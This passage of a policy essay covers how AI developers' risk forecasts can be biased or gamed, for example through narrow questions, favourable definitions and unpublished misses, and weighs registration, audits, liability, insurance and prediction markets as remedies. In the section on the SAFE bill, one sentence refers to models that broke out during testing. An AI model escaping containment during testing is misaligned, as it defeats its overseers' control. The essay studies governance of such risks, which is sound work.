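On the main outcome, the investigators did no better than someone who always forecasts 50%, and on the other two events they did much worse. They were worst at forecasting their own timetables, even though they had more control over these than over whether a treatment works. A developer's forecast of how quickly it will block new jailbreaks could easily have the same fault.

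Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, though their trials broadly resembled those of non-respondents. Nobody paid them, and the survey took about five minutes, so some may have answered carelessly. About three quarters of the trials had only non-commercial sponsors, so the study shows optimism without a large financial stake. It doesn't measure how much worse the forecasts would be if a billion-dollar launch depended on them.

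The team also asked for a forecast of whether serious side effects would exceed a set level. It never reported the results, because trials record side effects too inconsistently.

The investigators' forecasts did help distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones. Given one of each, the investigator running the successful trial had given the higher probability 76% of the time. The figure was only 52% for oncologists forecasting other people's trials, though on a different set of trials. A regulator could therefore use the investigators' rankings but adjust their probabilities. For example, trials that investigators thought would probably finish on time did so in 14% of cases, so the regulator could treat "probably" as a 14% chance. This adjustment stops working once forecasters anticipate it, because a developer that expects the regulator to triple its risk estimates can divide them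 by three before submitting them.

Being involved in a project doesn't always make forecasters more optimistic about it. In the earlier study of neurology trials, co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were.

### Why a penalty for inaccuracy is not enough

Suppose a developer believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing a severe incident in its first year. The regulator blocks any release with a forecast above 5%, so the developer reports 4%. If p is the true risk and r the reported risk, the expected Brier score is

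p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

If a developer believes the probability of an incident is 0.10, its expected Brier score is 0.0900 if it reports 0.10 and 0.0936 if it reports 0.04. The false report raises the expected score by only (0.10 − 0.04)², or 0.0036. If the regulator could score either forecast and fined the developer in proportion to its Brier score, honesty would be more profitable only if the fine per point exceeded about 278 times the gain from release.

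For a gain of $100 million, the fine would be $27.8 billion per point, which would punish honest developers too. A developer that correctly reports a 1% risk still has an expected score of 0.0099, so its expected fine would be $275 million, nearly three times its gain from the release.

In practice, an honest forecast of 10% would stop the release, so the regulator could not score it. The developer would then choose between not releasing, with no fine, and releasing with an expected score of 0.0936. A fine per point of about 11 times the gain from releasing would be enough to deter the release. But more than 98% of that expected fine comes from the possibility of an incident, so it mainly penalizes the developer for causing incidents, with a small adjustment for forecast accuracy.

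A developer may also report 4% in good faith, as many of the investigators probably did. A fine can't deter an honest underestimate, though it may make developers check their numbers more carefully.

### Low forecasts without a false number

A developer that writes its own questions can get under the 5% limit without saying anything untrue. Starting from the same model, with a 10% chance of a severe incident in a year, each of these forecasts would be correct:

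| Question | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| Will the model cause any severe incident within a year? | 10% |
| Will it do so within 90 days? | 2.6% |
| Will it cause a severe cyberattack? A weapons incident? An accident? (three separate questions) | 3.5% each |
| Will investigators trace a severe incident to the model within a year? | 4% |

(The figures assume a steady risk over the year, three independent and equally likely kinds of incident, and investigators who trace 40% of incidents to the model.)

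The definition of "severe" gives the developer more discretion over which harms to count. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, defines catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model helped with a hundred separate thefts of $50 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but no single theft would meet the threshold.

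The developer can also choose which outcomes to forecast. A company could publish careful forecasts of how often its chatbot will produce harassment and none of how often it will help with fraud. The reader would then get the wrong idea of the product even if every published number were accurate.

A company can also leave out the forecasts it got wrong. If 12 of its 20 forecasts turn out well and it publishes only those 12, its record looks perfect. Readers can't always tell when this has happened, because there are innocent reasons for not scoring a forecast. OpenAI said it had changed its simulation too much to check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5. That is plausible, but a company could also change its method after every release to avoid embarrassing comparisons.

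Developers usually also hold the data needed to check their forecasts. If a developer's own grader reads the logs, stricter or looser grading instructions can make a wrong forecast count as correct.

Finally, the developer can avoid writing down a probability. The July bill covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and an internal email putting the risk at 10% would be good evidence that the company had foreseen it. Staff who expect a lawsuit may prefer to discuss their worries in person, so liability can make a company's records less informative even while it makes the company more careful.

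### The case for trusting the developer

Developers still have the best evidence. They can read the logs of earlier models, they know which safeguards are unfinished, and they can run a simulation on millions of private conversations that outsiders aren't allowed to see. Excluding developers would lose the kind of knowledge that let investigators rank their own trials fairly well.

Repeated releases also expose bad forecasts, at least for common kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's five worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all too low. Outsiders know this because OpenAI registered the forecasts and published the results. The largest error was for a fairly harmless behaviour and probably came from a software difference, so it doesn't look like an attempt to get the model released.

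A developer's track record on severe incidents grows too slowly to reliably show that it understates risk. Suppose a developer forecasts a 4% chance of a severe incident for each of 20 releases when the true chance is 10%. Three incidents would be enough to reject the 4% forecast by the usual statistical standard, but the chance of at least three occurring is only about one in three.

An outside forecaster can have the opposite bias and overestimate risk. Suppose the true risk is 2% and the outsider says 6%. The developer loses a $100 million release and its customers lose the use of the model, while the outsider loses nothing. No outcome will show that the outsider was wrong. But if the outsider approves a model that later causes a disaster, people will remember who approved it. An outsider whose fees come from the developer has an incentive to underestimate risk, since a reputation for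 stopping releases may be bad for business.

### Registering forecasts and auditing the results

The research team could score the investigators only because each trial's planned size and end date had been publicly registered in advance. AI developers could likewise register the question, the forecast number and the rule for settling the question before each release. This would stop a company from changing the question afterwards. If the register listed every release, it would also make missing results visible.

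Registration doesn't fix a question that was too narrow from the start, or a forecast that is too low. To prevent narrow questions, someone other than the developer has to choose the questions, ideally the same ones for every company, so that one firm can't forecast harassment while its rival forecasts fraud.

Audits of outcomes address the developer's control over the data by having an auditor draw the sample from the logs and check the grades, as in the question about GPT-7 and self-harm. The auditor needs access to private conversations, which some users may reasonably dislike, and can check only what the logs record.

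Auditors also have their own incentives. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the books they approve, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the energy company Enron's accounts. The example is only partly reassuring, because Arthur Andersen knew that a scandal could ruin it and still approved the accounts.

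### Who reviews releases in 2026

The United States moved towards outside review in 2026, but no outsider yet has the legal power to stop a release. On December 3, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the September accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company must also set up an internal monitoring team, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

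Illinois has gone further with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has no equivalent in California or New York.

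NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer whose framework never mentions probabilities could therefore pass every audit while badly underestimating the harm from its models. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which a company with a $100 million release at stake could treat as a minor cost.

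*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the stronger bills before Congress, including a revised version of the FRONTIER bill.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who reviews | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by the company | None that binds the company |
| Illinois law | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Auditor hired by the company | Fines for violations |
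| FRONTIER | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Release would need approval |
| SAFE | Draft bill | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block a release |

SAFE is the only one of the bills that would have government staff test models themselves, and it would cover models before internal use as well as before release. That might have included some of the models that broke out during testing in July. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the bills is close to certain to pass, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

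The July version of FRONTIER comes closest to requiring a forecast. It defines risk controls as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A reviewer can't apply this definition without at least a rough probability in mind, though it doesn't require anyone to state one.

Under the same version, a verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This should discourage easy approvals, but it also rewards reviewers for reporting every problem they can imagine, much as companies protect themselves by listing many risks in their securities filings. Scoring the reviewers' probabilities would help, because a reviewer who gave every model a 30% risk would soon have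 a poor record on the models that were released.

Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. For its yearly compliance audits, the July bill forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it. In September, OpenAI endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A regulator could remove the auditor's most obvious incentive to please the developer by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on all developers.

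Government reviewers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted a national champion to launch first could influence the forecast as easily as the company could.

Auditors and evaluation methods are also in short supply. California and Virginia are still working out who should count as a qualified auditor. California's new laws create a register of AI auditors and working groups to set standards, while Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, says California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Even a good auditor may be a poor forecaster. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI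 Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is difficult to project how people will use or misuse an AI system. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Making the developer pay for the harm

Liability, a legal duty to compensate victims, targets the release decision instead of the forecast. Suppose a release would gain a developer $100 million but carry a 10% risk of a severe incident that does $10 billion of damage. If the developer expects to pay for all of the damage, its expected cost is $1 billion, ten times its gain. It therefore has a reason to find out the true risk, even if it reports a different one to the regulator.

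Liability deters less when victims can't trace the harm to the model. If they succeed in only one case out of 20, the expected cost falls to $50 million and the release is profitable again. The same thing happens if the company can pay only $500 million before it goes bankrupt. The largest developers could pay far more than that, so liability may work tolerably well for a $10 billion incident, but it can't work for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns.

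The SAFE bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such actions are probably among the easier ones to trace, since an agent that breaks into a company's network leaves logs on both sides. Harm from someone acting on a chatbot's advice is much harder to prove.

Lawmakers could also require a written forecast for every release, so that not having one is a violation. This would reduce the incentive to avoid writing forecasts down. They could go further and bar lawyers from using a good-faith forecast as evidence of negligence. But victims would then lose some useful evidence, and a company could try to protect damaging documents by calling them forecasts. I expect the first change would be easier to defend.

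### What an insurer would charge

An insurer has reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it guesses too low and loses customers to cheaper rivals if it guesses too high. Neither the developer nor the cautious outsider faces both penalties. That makes an insurance premium an attractive forecast, if insurers know enough about the risk to set it accurately.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could cover AI agents. Insurers would base the price on the expected loss, then adjust it for the system's design and safeguards, the industry using it, and the chance that many customers claim at once. To measure exposure, they could work with developers to track how much each customer uses its agents.

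Insurers normally use past claims to estimate how often incidents happen. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Trout and colleagues therefore propose using the system's test scores as a partial substitute for claims data, as insurers already do with simulated break-ins when they sell cyber insurance.

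To turn a test score into a price, an insurer has to know how losses differ between high-scoring and low-scoring systems, and it can learn this only from a record of actual losses. Such a record hardly exists. Most current losses from agents would fall under ordinary cyber, professional or general liability policies that never mention AI, so insurers can't easily separate them out. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database that combines public incidents with insurers' private data, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

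Insurers may not yet be well informed about their customers, either. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers also risk many claims at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments and one defect could affect most of an insurer's customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all come from one defect in a shared model, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second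 the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge for it.

Dividing an insurance premium by the payout overstates the insurer's estimate of the risk, because part of the premium covers costs, reserves and profit. If a developer pays $60 million for a policy that pays out $1 billion after a severe incident, the ratio is 6%. But if a third of the premium covers those other items, the insurer's estimate is 4%. The premium also doesn't reflect damage beyond the $1 billion limit, because the insurer pays the same amount whether the incident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

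For the largest risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, Trout and colleagues suggest special arrangements, including government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to question their forecasts. But they would all share an interest in low estimates for the industry as a whole. Trout and several other contributors work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market for it, so their forecast that coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 also deserves some caution.

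### Employees who know and bet

A company could ask its own staff to forecast incidents through an internal prediction market of the kind Abaluck suggests. An engineer who doubts a safeguard could then bet on an incident without confronting a manager. OpenAI's testers had only a vague feeling that something was off with GPT-4o, and the market price might have shown how many of them shared it. Such a market needs enough traders, real anonymity, and managers who look at the price before deciding whether to release a model.

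A public prediction market in May 2023 showed how much information insiders can add to a market's price, and how much they can hide. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. On May 20, a user of Manifold, a website where people bet play money, opened a market on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the probability from 50% to 10%.

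Then people who knew about the statement began to buy. At least one of them had seen the text, the signatories and the release date a week early, and told two others. Their bets drove the price up, so attentive outsiders could work out that something was coming. But several insiders agreed not to bid above 55% so they could keep buying at a low price, and some filled the comments with jokes that persuaded other traders it was a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, yet put the chance at only 55% the day before the statement appeared.

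The price was therefore more accurate than outsiders' guesses but much less accurate than what the insiders knew. Play money was enough to produce this behaviour, and real money would presumably strengthen it. Employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG have allegedly used inside information to profit on prediction markets (Parisi, 2026, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*).

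The Center for AI Safety had asked the market's creator to delete it, fearing that a leak would spoil the launch. A leak about a dangerous model could do more damage. If the price of "Will someone break this model's safeguards by Friday?" jumps from 5% to 60%, attackers learn that the model probably has a weakness.

Unlike bets on a statement, bets on incidents also give engineers a reason to keep quiet about flaws. An engineer who finds a flaw and bets on an incident will lose the bet if the company fixes the flaw. Critics of Kalshi's drug contracts worry about tampering for a similar reason. A developer could limit the danger by keeping the market internal, capping the stakes, and paying more for a reported flaw than anyone could win by betting on it.
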